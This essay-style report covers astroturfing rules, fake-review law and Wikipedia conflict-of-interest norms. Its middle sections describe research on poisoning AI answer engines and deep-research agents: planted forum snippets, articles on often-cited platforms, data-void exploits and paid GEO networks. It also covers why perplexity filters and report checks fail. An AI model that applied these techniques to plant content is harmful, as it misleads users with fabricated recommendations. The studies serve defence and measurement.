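### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

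Facebook had to write a rule against astroturfing that its staff could enforce. In 2018, it began announcing that it was removing accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, defined this as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. The company stressed that it judged behaviour and not content, so it could remove a network whose posts were all true. It later added that fake accounts had to be central to the operation, at least in the most serious cases.

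Critics such as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected that Facebook had never clearly defined "coordinated" or "inauthentic". In 2020, teenagers on TikTok encouraged each other to reserve seats at a Trump rally in Tulsa they did not plan to attend. They coordinated and misled the organisers, but many people regarded it as a prank or a protest. If nobody can tell in advance whether such a case breaks the rule, the company can decide based on whom it wants to remove.

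Research supports the criticism of both words. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) compared known influence campaigns on Twitter with four ordinary groups of users. All four groups showed some coordination, and the political ones shared some patterns with the campaigns. The paper concludes that coordination is a spectrum, and that a yes-or-no decision would label too many accounts as part of a disinformation campaign.

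"Inauthentic" is no easier to define. *Trend Alert* (2021) studied campaigns in India's 2019 election in which organisers used WhatsApp groups to give supporters lists of prewritten tweets to post at the same time. But many participants were volunteers who supported the cause, unlike China's government employees. The paper treats this as "astroturfing with genuine support" and leaves open whether it is authentic political participation.

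Language models make such campaigns harder to recognise. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post messages that a central organiser has written with AI. Large campaigns used to need templates, and the identical posts gave them away. Now the wording can vary as much as it would among strangers. The accounts are real and the people may mean what they post, so a rule that defines astroturfing by its use of fake accounts would miss these campaigns.

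However, readers still wrongly think that a thousand people separately decided to speak and found their own words, when one organiser decided for them. The volunteers' sincerity is evidence that a thousand people support the cause, but not that they checked any factual claim in the message. The campaign may therefore deserve considerable weight in an answer about what voters want, but hardly any in an answer about whether a politician's unemployment figures are right.

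This suggests a more precise test than whether behaviour is inauthentic: whether the campaign leads people to believe something false about its sources. Anthropic's ban on content that misrepresents its "origin, authorship, or independence" is closer to this test. But applying the ban still requires finding out who was behind the content, and search companies usually have less information about that than social networks, which can at least see how their own accounts behave.

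### Fake reviews and hidden sponsors in consumer law

Consumer law is more precise than Facebook's rule because it prohibits specific deceptive practices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits businesses from buying or selling fake reviews and testimonials, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also requires company insiders to disclose their connection clearly in certain cases. Google's spam policies only awkwardly covered the testimonial from an invented customer who had used an antivirus program for six years, but the maker who wrote it clearly violates the FTC's rule.

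Another section, *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024), prohibits a business from misrepresenting, "expressly or by implication", that a website it controls provides independent reviews of a category that includes its own products. An antivirus maker that sets up ten "independent" comparison sites breaks this rule even if every test result on them is accurate. A firm that ranks itself first in a list on its own website generally doesn't break it, because it isn't pretending that someone else made the list.

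In its questions and answers, the FTC explains that the rule doesn't tell influencers when to disclose a relationship with a brand, although hiding one could violate the more general FTC Act. Consumers can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the FTC. In December 2025 it was using a standard warning letter that gave businesses five working days to describe how they would comply.

Britain has gone further by giving publishers duties too. Since 6 April 2025, fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive have been automatically unfair, according to the *Fake reviews guidance* of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Traders that publish reviews must take steps to keep banned ones out. The law firm CMS notes in *No more faux five-stars* that penalties can reach 10% of a company's global turnover. EM Law (2025) reported that when the CMA checked more than 100 websites in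 July 2025, more than half lacked an adequate policy on fake reviews or explained theirs poorly.

A European Union directive has prohibited traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews since May 2022. Its earlier provisions forbid traders from posing as consumers, or from paying for editorial content that promotes a product without disclosing the payment. These older provisions cover hidden sponsorship more directly than the FTC's rule on reviews does.

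Legislators wrote all of these rules with human readers in mind, and it is uncertain how far they apply to content meant for AI. They probably cover a fake review site whoever reads it. The American provision concerns what a business misrepresents about its site, and doesn't specify whether the reader is a person or a crawler. If an answer engine repeats the site's verdict and somebody buys the program because of it, the site has still misled a consumer.

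The argument is weaker for text that only a machine will see. The FTC's rule defines a testimonial partly by what consumers are likely to believe about it, and consumers can't form beliefs about text they never read. A regulator could reply that consumers receive the testimonial through the engine's answer, but the answer may repeat only the recommendation and leave out the invented customer. The general ban on deceptive practices might still apply, though the regulator would have to show that the hidden text influenced what consumers were told.

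Under British law, publishers' duties extend to information derived from reviews, such as average ratings. An AI-written summary of customer reviews on a shop's website seems to count as such information. It is less clear whether the operator of an answer engine that sums up reviews from other companies' sites has the same duties. If so, the operator would have to take reasonable steps against fake reviews and could not simply blame whoever wrote them.

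All of this law concerns trade, so it would not cover the posts from Zhanggong, the pro-Russian comments or the Indian hashtag campaigns, where nobody was selling anything. Governments have good reason to be more careful about regulating political speech, since a law against misleading people about how many citizens share an opinion could easily be used against citizens who really hold it.

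## Campaigns and experiments aimed at answer engines

Laws against fake reviews and hidden sponsors are based on the assumption that planted content changes what people believe or buy. For planted content to do this through an answer engine, the engine has to retrieve the page and perhaps cite it, the answer has to mention the planted product or claim, and the user has to act on the answer. Researchers have often measured citations and mentions, but hardly ever what users do afterwards.

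### Thirteen words on a forum page

Deep-research agents are answer engines that run many searches on one question and write a long report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages of user-generated content (UGC). Running many searches may therefore protect the agents less than it seems to, even though outsiders cannot predict the queries.

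The three researchers, who work at Cornell Tech, used 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, cryptocurrency, brunch restaurants and how to cancel an internet contract. They ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were UGC, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same UGC page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

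Outsiders can see only the pages that commercial agents cite. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. OpenAI's agent may avoid forum posts, or it may read them without citing them.

The researchers then simulated an attack on the three open agents. They considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on real forums, so they altered search results before they reached the agent. For each agent and topic, they chose the UGC page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its snippet to recommend something that doesn't exist. One addition praised an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, and Co-STORM's report then called it "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican food near Austin.

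The chance that a report names the invented entity is the product of two other chances:

P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named | exposed)

A report counts as exposed if the agent received the altered snippet while preparing it.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the added words | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Cited the altered page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Named the invented entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
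| Named it, among exposed reports | 51% | 49% | 38% |

Because of the added words, 22–37% of all reports, and 38–51% of the exposed ones, named an entity that doesn't exist. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it was exposed to the page, but named the entity only half the time, so counting citations would have exaggerated the attacker's success. Altering the three most frequent pages instead of one raised the share of all reports naming the entity to 33–46%.

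Results varied widely by topic, although each topic had only about 16 questions. Among exposed reports on antivirus software, STORM named the invented program in 60%, Co-STORM in 50% and OmniThink in 20%. The three systems named an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of exposed reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the agents were never exposed because their searches did not return the chosen pages.

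The snippet test favors the attacker by assuming that a search engine would choose the planted words for its snippet, which is unlikely for a comment at the bottom of a long thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, using three pages per topic. The planted text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18–31% of all reports named the entity.

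A real attacker would also have to get past moderators, whom the simulation left out. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports, so the percentages may not hold for current commercial agents.

### Blocking, filtering and checking

The simplest defence that Zhang and colleagues tested was to stop Co-STORM from using eight platforms for user-generated content. This blocks the attack on those platforms, but Co-STORM did not look for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' score from a grading model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

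These figures show very little harm from blocking, although the researchers conclude that it degrades the reports. They say the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and would not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question such as how to cancel an internet contract, where the company's own page may be the least helpful source, but nobody has measured the loss. Blocking UGC also would not stop anyone from planting a page on another site.

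Perplexity filters did worse. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and filters that remove high-perplexity text can catch attacks made of garbled words. But when the researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, the planted text was easier to predict, presumably because forum users write less smoothly than a language model does. The usual filter would have discarded real people's posts and kept the planted ones. Reversing it to flag unusually predictable text would not help much. Given one planted snippet and one ordinary one, the best of three such measures would pick out the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

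Checking the finished reports also failed. A report with a planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on different questions in the same topic were to each other. This is a weak test, since two answers to the same question should be similar anyway. Still, it is hard to see how such a check could work, because one extra recommendation barely changes a long report and an operator would not have a clean version for comparison.

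Having a language model inspect each snippet is a more promising defence, but the researchers did not test its accuracy. They estimate that inspecting only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of calls an agent makes to its model, and inspecting everything would add 33–61%. A small trained classifier would need less computation, but they point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train it on. Li and colleagues made their own examples for GEO Defender.

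### An invented concept on ten engines

The simulation can't show whether commercial engines would pick up a real post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* on ten engines: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services.

The researchers first recorded which sites the engines cited in answers to 120 questions. Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, had the most concentrated citations, with 71% going to 20 domains. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms behind frequently cited domains, and met low or medium barriers on 15 of them.

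In April 2026, the researchers posted 27 articles on nine platforms that the engines often cited. On each platform, they posted one article about a concept they had made up, one arguing for an opinion in a technology debate, and one about a made-up product. The articles contained markers, meaning distinctive phrases or figures that the engines had not used before, so that the researchers could recognize their material even in an answer that did not cite it.

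| Topic | Engines citing an article within seven days | Answers citing an article* | Answers containing a marker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

*Counted from the day an engine first cited an article on that topic.

Over the whole week and all three topics, the engines cited the articles in 17.5% of answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%. Here too, how often an engine cited the articles did not match how often it repeated a marker. Once Perplexity had started citing the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao, a Chinese assistant made by ByteDance, repeated a marker in 66%.

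Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, told marketers that the other topics mostly failed. That fairly summarizes the table, but not the whole study. Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, in areas such as food, shopping and entertainment, and posted about each on three platforms. Nine of the ten were each cited by at least one engine, and the most widely cited topic appeared in eight.

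Competition from other pages probably explains some of the difference. The web already had plenty of material on the technology debate, and questions about whether to buy the invented product could bring up pages about real products. The researchers caution that the topics also differed in other ways, so they can't isolate one cause.

Where they posted mattered more than how often. In five matched comparisons, they put one article on a platform that engines often cited and a similar one on a platform that engines rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared in answers sooner. The best of the less-cited platforms needed 20 posts before any engine cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. On a single popular platform, 20 articles about one invented topic got 128 citations, about five times the 24 that a single article about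 another topic got.

On the eleventh day of a longer test, the researchers deleted all 27 articles. Doubao was still citing those about the invented concept when the test ended four days later. Correcting or removing a page therefore doesn't immediately correct the answers based on it.

The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented scientific technique. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. An attempt can therefore cost very little, but a single purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such services succeed.

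### Data voids

The hot-dog contest succeeded in a data void, a topic with few good pages. A collaborator on the same BBC test also succeeded in one, with a post describing a Google update that never happened. According to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, AI Overviews presented the update as fact within 24 hours.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied such voids systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They made up 56 harmless false stories, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation.

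The stories followed five strategies that Golebiewski and boyd had identified in ordinary web search:

- **Breaking news:** attach a false claim to a recent event, before reliable reports appear. One page used the 2026 Singapore Airshow to claim that small aircraft are always red.
- **New terms:** coin a phrase that nobody else has written about.
- **Outdated terms:** give a new meaning to a phrase that has fallen out of use.
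- **Fragmented concepts:** rename a familiar idea, so that searches miss the good pages about it.
- **Loaded questions:** get people to ask something that presupposes a conspiracy.

Breaking news worked best, with odds of success about 3.6 times the average, and loaded questions worked worst, at about 0.3 times. The researchers suggest that engines favour recent pages and may be more cautious about conspiracies, but did not test either explanation.

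The website hosting a page made an even bigger difference. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 38% of ChatGPT's answers and 78% of Gemini's. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 14–43% of answers, depending on the engine. The 15 pages on new sites that they had not submitted never appeared. Features that GEO guides recommend, such as statistics and citations, had no detectable effect. Only ten pages lacked them, so the test could have missed a small effect. Good writing may also matter less when a page has no competitors.

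Users could do little to protect themselves. Sceptical questions reduced the planted pages' success only slightly, and the difference could have been chance. Such questions did prompt more warnings, but only 27% of all answers that cited or used a planted page expressed any doubt about it.

All of these questions contained the planted term or claim, so the experiment applies to people who have already heard the story and want to look it up. An antivirus maker that invents a security certificate could probably control an engine's answers about that certificate. That would be much easier than getting the maker's program into the answer when someone asks which antivirus to buy.

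### From the answer to the user

None of these experiments measured whether anyone believed an answer or bought anything because of it. Martinez reviewed the research up to July 2026 and concluded that a page the engine has already retrieved can change the answer, but that no technique had been shown to consistently affect, across engines and over time, whether people find a site, click or buy.

The gap is understandable, because an experiment that gave real users false recommendations could harm them. The studies of political comments and Amazon reviews found that people respond to planted opinions they see directly. An answer engine might weaken this effect by adding context and warnings, or strengthen it by presenting the opinion as its own conclusion.

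Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* interviews Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg, who invented a disease called bixonimania. She and her colleagues filled their fake studies of it with obvious jokes, but chatbots described the disease as real. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that some scientists then cited the fake studies in their own work, apparently without reading them. This suggests that even experts don't always check what they cite, but it doesn't show that AI answers misled them, because they may have found the studies without a chatbot's help.

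### Supplement forums on Reddit

People other than researchers also plant content. After a draft of the Cornell Tech paper became public, moderators of Reddit supplement forums acknowledged that others were already trying such attacks. At least one forum changed how it moderates posts in response.

People on these forums discuss substances such as peptides, short chains of amino acids that people take in the hope of building muscle or healing faster. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved most of these substances, and good evidence about them is scarce. A buyer who wants advice may find little except other users' experiences, which makes a forum post valuable to a seller.

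To estimate the possible damage, Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 health questions from forums such as r/Supplements, r/Peptides and r/biohacking and put them to Co-STORM. They added a recommendation for a nonexistent compound to the snippet of one page. The agent was exposed to the recommendation on 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, 10% of the total. This rate was lower than in the main experiment, probably because the questions were more varied and led to the same page less often.

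This was also a simulation, and nobody has published a count of how often real sellers' posts reach AI answers. For now, volunteer moderators do much of the work of keeping those posts out, without pay from the AI companies whose users they protect.

### China after the Apollo-9 broadcast

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme demonstrated a GEO service by having it promote a nonexistent wristband called the Apollo-9. Within days, major AI assistants were recommending the wristband as the best in its category.

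Chinese law already required advertisements to be recognizable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applied this to unlabelled promotion online. After the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI. A September bulletin named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. Because the advertising rule requires disclosure, an unlabelled article promoting a client breaks it even if the article is entirely true.

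Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one network that sells such articles. They bought two articles about an invented company and noted which accounts published them. Then they searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients, and kept those that showed signs of coordination, such as copied titles or posts about one client on the same day. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms and analysed 1,985, which had published about 466,000 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary products such as bicycles, skincare and liver-support tablets.

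The accounts often posed as news outlets or experts, but their median follower count on the video platform Bilibili was nine. The network evidently depends on search engines and AI assistants, rather than followers, to find its articles.

Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages that the engines cited. Counting copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%. The 20% figure is an upper limit because it includes genuine press coverage. Baidu's Wenxin cited the network most, often through Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

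In a separate set of 14 questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. The clients' rate is high for little-known brands, but the researchers couldn't tell how much the network contributed, because they could not observe what the engines would have said without it and some clients had independent coverage. Clients that published more articles were not named more often. Some clients appeared in nearly every answer and others in almost none, so a vendor that promises reliable results is overpromising.

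Since June 2024, a network of 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming its client, a bicycle maker. Many ranked road-bike brands as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. In the clearest sign of influence, Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers and cited a network article in one of them. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

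The network kept posting after the broadcast, but changed its style. Rankings, the programme's main example, fell from 50% of the network's Bilibili articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles framed as buyers' questions became more common. The bicycle campaign changed abruptly in early September, when many of its new articles warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then gave the client's "real" position. The timing fits the regulator's bulletin, but Tang and colleagues could not establish a link. An engine that had learned to discount rankings would have missed the new articles, even though the same accounts published them.

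### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a political counterpart, is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish in dozens of languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. It concluded that the network was succeeding at "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it through training or search.

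Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They attributed those references to data voids rather than a flood of disinformation, as Guerra and colleagues note.

The choice of questions can explain much of the gap. NewsGuard started with 15 false stories that it knew the network had spread. It asked about each one neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone trying to spread it. Reliable outlets often ignore obscure rumours, so questions about them are especially likely to turn up few reliable sources. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story in 33% of answers to questions like these, and never otherwise. If only 15% of an audit's questions were of this kind, it would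 find a rate of about 5%. Both audits could therefore be accurate about the same chatbot. NewsGuard's figure measures the risk to someone who asks about a planted story, not the share of ordinary answers that contain propaganda.

Neither percentage shows the cause, but the two explanations imply different results. If flooding works, publishing more articles should increase influence even where good sources exist. If voids are the problem, one page should be enough where good sources are missing, and a thousand should have little effect where good sources exist.

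Most of the evidence from retrieval favours data voids over volume as the explanation. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page per story. The Chinese network's most prolific clients were not named more often than the others, and Liu and colleagues got nothing from 40 posts on a self-hosted blog. But posting more on a popular platform did bring some extra citations. These experiments can't rule out grooming through training data, where repetition may matter more and the effects could take years to appear.

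The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Suppose an engine gives its model the five best pages on a rumour, and the only pages available are 1,000 copies of the same false article. A fact-checker then publishes one good page. If the engine effectively picked five pages at random, the correction would reach the model only about 0.5% of the time, and the fact-checker would need hundreds more pages to compete. Blocking the network would be the only practical defence. But if the engine prefers relevant pages from established sites, the fact-checker's page will usually be among the five, however many copies the network publishes, although the other four will still be copies of the false article.

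Tang and colleagues found a real example in a stock-advisory firm that regulators had penalized. The firm was a client of the network, which had published articles defending it. When the researchers asked whether the firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers still mentioned the penalty, drawing on good information that already existed.

An official denial doesn't always stop AI platforms from repeating false claims. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a test in which the software company Ahrefs invented a paperweight maker called Xarumei and spread conflicting stories about it. Almost all of the eight AI platforms tested used the made-up stories, although the brand's own website explicitly denied them. A critic, Roger Montti, argued that Ahrefs had misread its results. Because Xarumei was invented, the platforms had no reason to trust its website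 more than the other sources. They would have more reason to trust a public health agency or an established newspaper.

Better sources also can't fill every void in time. Someone can invent a new term in a minute. Breaking news worked best in Guerra and colleagues' experiment because false claims can appear before reporters establish the facts. Publishers may also hesitate to correct an obscure rumour, since the correction can bring it to people who would otherwise never have heard of it.

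A fact-checker who decides to publish has to make sure engines find the page. That means using the rumour's wording in the title, choosing a site that engines already cite, and perhaps asking other organizations to publish corrections too. The Pravda network and the GEO vendors use much the same methods.

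## Hard cases: open, honest and coordinated

A fact-checker who asks ten organizations to publish the same correction is running a coordinated campaign, in which several sites publish content under a common plan. The Chinese network of 3,755 accounts was also running one, and many of its accounts posed as news outlets or experts. The posing is enough to condemn the network. It is harder to say whether coordination is wrong when everything a campaign publishes is true and every page names who is behind it.

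Wikipedia's volunteers faced this question long before answer engines existed, because anyone can edit the site and many people have something to promote.

### Wikipedia's rules for interested editors

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline applies to people who edit about themselves, their families, their employers or their clients. They should disclose the connection, propose changes on the article's discussion (or "talk") page instead of editing the article, and let other editors decide. The terms of use of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, also require paid editors to name their employer and client.

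Under the guideline, a conflict of interest depends on a person's position, as with a judge married to one of the parties. An antivirus maker's employee who wants to correct a wrong price has a conflict even if the correction is right. This avoids the guesswork about motives that made the intent test so hard to apply. Simply believing in a cause doesn't count as a conflict.

Disclosed and accurate text can still fail review. Under the guideline, reviewers should search for independent sources themselves and look for "unnecessary detail that may have been added to overwhelm something negative". The guideline also treats adding many references to one's own work, and none to other researchers', as a form of spamming, with no exception for good research.

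Editors are more likely than readers to see these disclosures. In 2012, a Munich court ruled that company edits meant to influence customers were covert advertising, and that nobody could expect readers to search talk pages for an editor's affiliation. An answer engine that retrieves an article presumably doesn't retrieve its talk page.

### A PR firm and its middlemen

In January 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported a serious breach of these rules, in which Portland Communications hired middlemen to edit articles for clients including Qatar. The Bureau spoke to six former employees and analysed the edits. It found that the edits had qualified criticism of Qatar or buried it under favourable material, and had obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. The Bureau said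 Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before and used a middleman to hide its role. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau.

A follow-up, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, objected to people using the story as proof that Wikipedia was corrupt. This is consistent with the original story, because if volunteers usually remove false statements, a paid editor has more to gain from true but favourable ones. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told the Bureau that small edits make a narrative credible because people hardly notice them.

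If Portland had disclosed its client and proposed the same paragraphs on the talk page, it would not have deceived the editors. But a reviewer would still have had good reason to reject them, because they pushed the deaths of migrant workers further down the page.

### Experiments on tourists, chemists and judges

Researchers have also edited Wikipedia with accurate text to measure its influence. For *Wikipedia Matters* (2020), Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues selected 60 Spanish cities with fairly short articles. For each city, they picked two of four languages at random (Dutch, French, German and Italian). In August 2014, they added about two paragraphs and a photo to the city's article in those languages, mostly by translating what Spanish Wikipedia said about sights and culture. Spanish hotels record where their guests live, so the researchers could check whether a better German article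 brought more visitors from Germany.

Hotel nights rose by about 9% compared with the cities and languages that received no additions, although the margin of error reaches almost to zero. The rise was about 33% where the article had been very short, and there was no effect where it was already well developed. These figures exclude the Dutch articles because one Dutch editor removed all the additions to them within a day.

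The 9% is a difference between two groups and doesn't measure how many extra nights Spain gained. Suppose two cities each receive 3,000 nights a month from French tourists, and a better French article moves 130 of them from one city to the other. The cities now have 3,130 and 2,870 nights, a gap of 9%, but nobody has made an extra trip. Hinnosaar and colleagues think some of the effect probably came from rerouted tourists, but had too little data to tell how much.

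Thompson and Hanley (2017) found in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* that scientists respond to Wikipedia too. PhD students wrote 43 articles on chemistry topics that the site lacked, and the researchers posted a random half. Over the following months, the wording of new chemistry papers shifted toward the posted articles more than toward the unposted ones. Scaling up from 41 papers at one publisher, the researchers roughly estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

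Papers cited in the posted articles also received 91% more citations than papers cited in the unposted ones, though one of the three statistical models showed no clear effect. Wikipedia may have led chemists to good research, but the researchers acknowledge that some chemists may have cited papers after reading only the Wikipedia article.

Online summaries of court decisions can influence even judges. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), law students and teachers summarized 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers matched the decisions in pairs by area of law, year and past citations, and posted one summary from each pair online. Posting a summary raised a decision's citations in the High Court by 66%. It had no detectable effect in the two higher courts, where judges have more assistants for each judgment. Across all courts,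 citations rose by 23%, with weaker statistical support.

The judgments also used wording similar to that of the summaries. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion became more common, while citations to decisions the judge set aside did not. If the lawyers on each side had been the only ones reading Wikipedia, both kinds of citation should have increased. This suggests that some judges or their staff read it too, although the researchers can't rule out other explanations.

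### Were these readers manipulated?

None of these readers knew about the experiments, and the articles changed what some of them did. But hidden influence alone isn't manipulation, and the articles do well on most of the six tests, especially informed acceptance. A tourist who learned that economists had translated a paragraph about a castle would have no reason to find the castle less interesting.

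The judges are a harder case. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiment, calls it a "friendly stress-test". Two university ethics boards approved it, and law faculty wrote the summaries or supervised the students who did. A judge who learned this would probably trust the summaries more, but the judges couldn't see it, and for all they knew the author had an agenda. By using the summaries anyway, they took a risk with the cases of litigants who were entitled to an expert ruling. That is a fault in how the judges used the summaries, and the authors did nothing to mislead them.

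The researchers' openness is easier to criticize. Hinnosaar and colleagues created 16 accounts to upload their text, and explained the project when a German administrator asked whether they had a commercial interest. They used each account for a different set of cities, so they weren't using several accounts to fake agreement about one city. Still, they could easily have put a note about the project on every account.

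The experiments are also easy to defend because the researchers chose at random which articles to post, so the selection didn't favour a client. Suppose instead that a law firm with a case before the High Court posts accurate summaries of only the 77 decisions that help its client most. If judges respond as they did in the experiment, they will cite those decisions more often. The other side would have a serious complaint even though every summary is true, and a judge who knew how the firm had chosen the decisions would look for the missing ones. Thompson and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, in which judges overlook precedents that nobody has summarized.

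Disclosure would help if the judge saw it. A note on the firm's Wikipedia user page would satisfy part of the site's rules, but probably no judge would see it. A signed collection on the firm's own website, titled "Decisions supporting our client's position", would mislead hardly anyone.

### Volunteers who edit together

At an edit-a-thon, people meet for a day, often in a library or museum, to write Wikipedia articles on a theme such as women in science. Guerrilla Skepticism on Wikipedia, a group founded by Susan Gerbic, trains volunteers to improve articles on subjects such as psychics and alternative medicine from a sceptical point of view. Both are coordinated efforts, but neither has to involve payment or a conflict of interest.

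If twenty volunteers in a library each write a different biography, their coordination only saves effort. It becomes a problem if the same twenty all support deleting a paragraph on one talk page, without saying that they belong to a group. Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by discussion, and the other editors will think that twenty people reached the same view independently. By the earlier calculation about corroborating sources, their agreement may be little more evidence than one opinion. The volunteers could correct this impression by saying how they came to the discussion.

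Guerrilla Skepticism has done much of its organizing away from Wikipedia, and this invites suspicion even when the edits are good. In 2022, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that rules on disputes, advised the group that it would be more transparent if it had a visible presence on the site.

The volunteers' choice of subject does no harm by itself, since a new biography of a woman chemist doesn't remove anyone else's. But their choice of evidence within an article can do harm. If they add every failed trial of a herbal remedy and leave out the successful ones, they give a false picture, even if they cite each trial correctly. Length matters too, because ten accurate paragraphs of criticism can make readers overlook one accurate paragraph on the other side. Believing in the cause doesn't excuse a volunteer who knowingly adds a false claim.

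Outside review can catch many of these faults because any stranger can change or remove what the group writes, but it is not very consistent. The Dutch editor deleted the same kind of travel information that French, German and Italian editors mostly kept. In those three languages, 93% of the text was still there about four months later. Editors also sent back some of the chemistry articles for reasons such as being too technical. Review makes it harder for one group to control an article, but it sometimes removes accurate text.

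### A health agency fills a data void

Suppose people ask answer engines about a new muscle-building peptide, and the only pages about it are forum posts by sellers. This is a data void, so a single good page could change the answers. A national health agency publishes one under its own name, with links to the few existing studies and a title that matches what buyers ask. The agency wants answer engines to use the page, as should the people who rely on them.

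Inventing victims would still be manipulation, but an honest mistake about the dose would not be. Nothing else on the web will contradict a mistake, though, so the agency should check its facts more carefully than it would on a widely covered topic.

The agency could also have its staff post the same warning while posing as worried former users. That would change the verdict, because it is astroturfing even if the risk is real.

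Next, the agency asks ten hospitals to publish the warning. This helps engines find it, and is acceptable if each hospital says that it is repeating the agency's advice. Otherwise, readers may think that eleven institutions examined the evidence. If the hospitals' pharmacists check the studies, and would refuse to publish a weak warning, their agreement adds evidence and the hospitals can say so.

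The hardest change to judge is an omission. Suppose one small trial found that the peptide speeds up healing, and the agency doesn't mention it for fear of encouraging buyers. Everything on the page remains true, and the motive is to protect people. The omission may not matter much to someone who asks whether the peptide is safe, but someone who asks whether it works would rightly object. The agency could instead report the trial and explain why it proves little.

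Wikipedia has a stricter guideline for officials, which says government employees should not edit articles about their own agencies or about controversial political topics. That rule would be too strict for the whole web, where citizens need to hear from their governments, but the reason for it also applies there. If little had been published about police violence, a ministry could fill the gap with signed, accurate pages about new police stations. The pages would be honest about who wrote them but wouldn't help anyone who asked about the violence.

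### Thousands of accurate articles for AI readers

Thompson and Hanley encourage governments and other organizations to publish on Wikipedia. They paid students $100 per article and estimate, very roughly, that this spreads research about 120 times as cost-effectively as traditional methods. Thompson and colleagues suggest paying experts to improve legal articles, perhaps through the courts or a bar association. Both proposals were meant to help human readers, but answer engines can also draw on the same articles.

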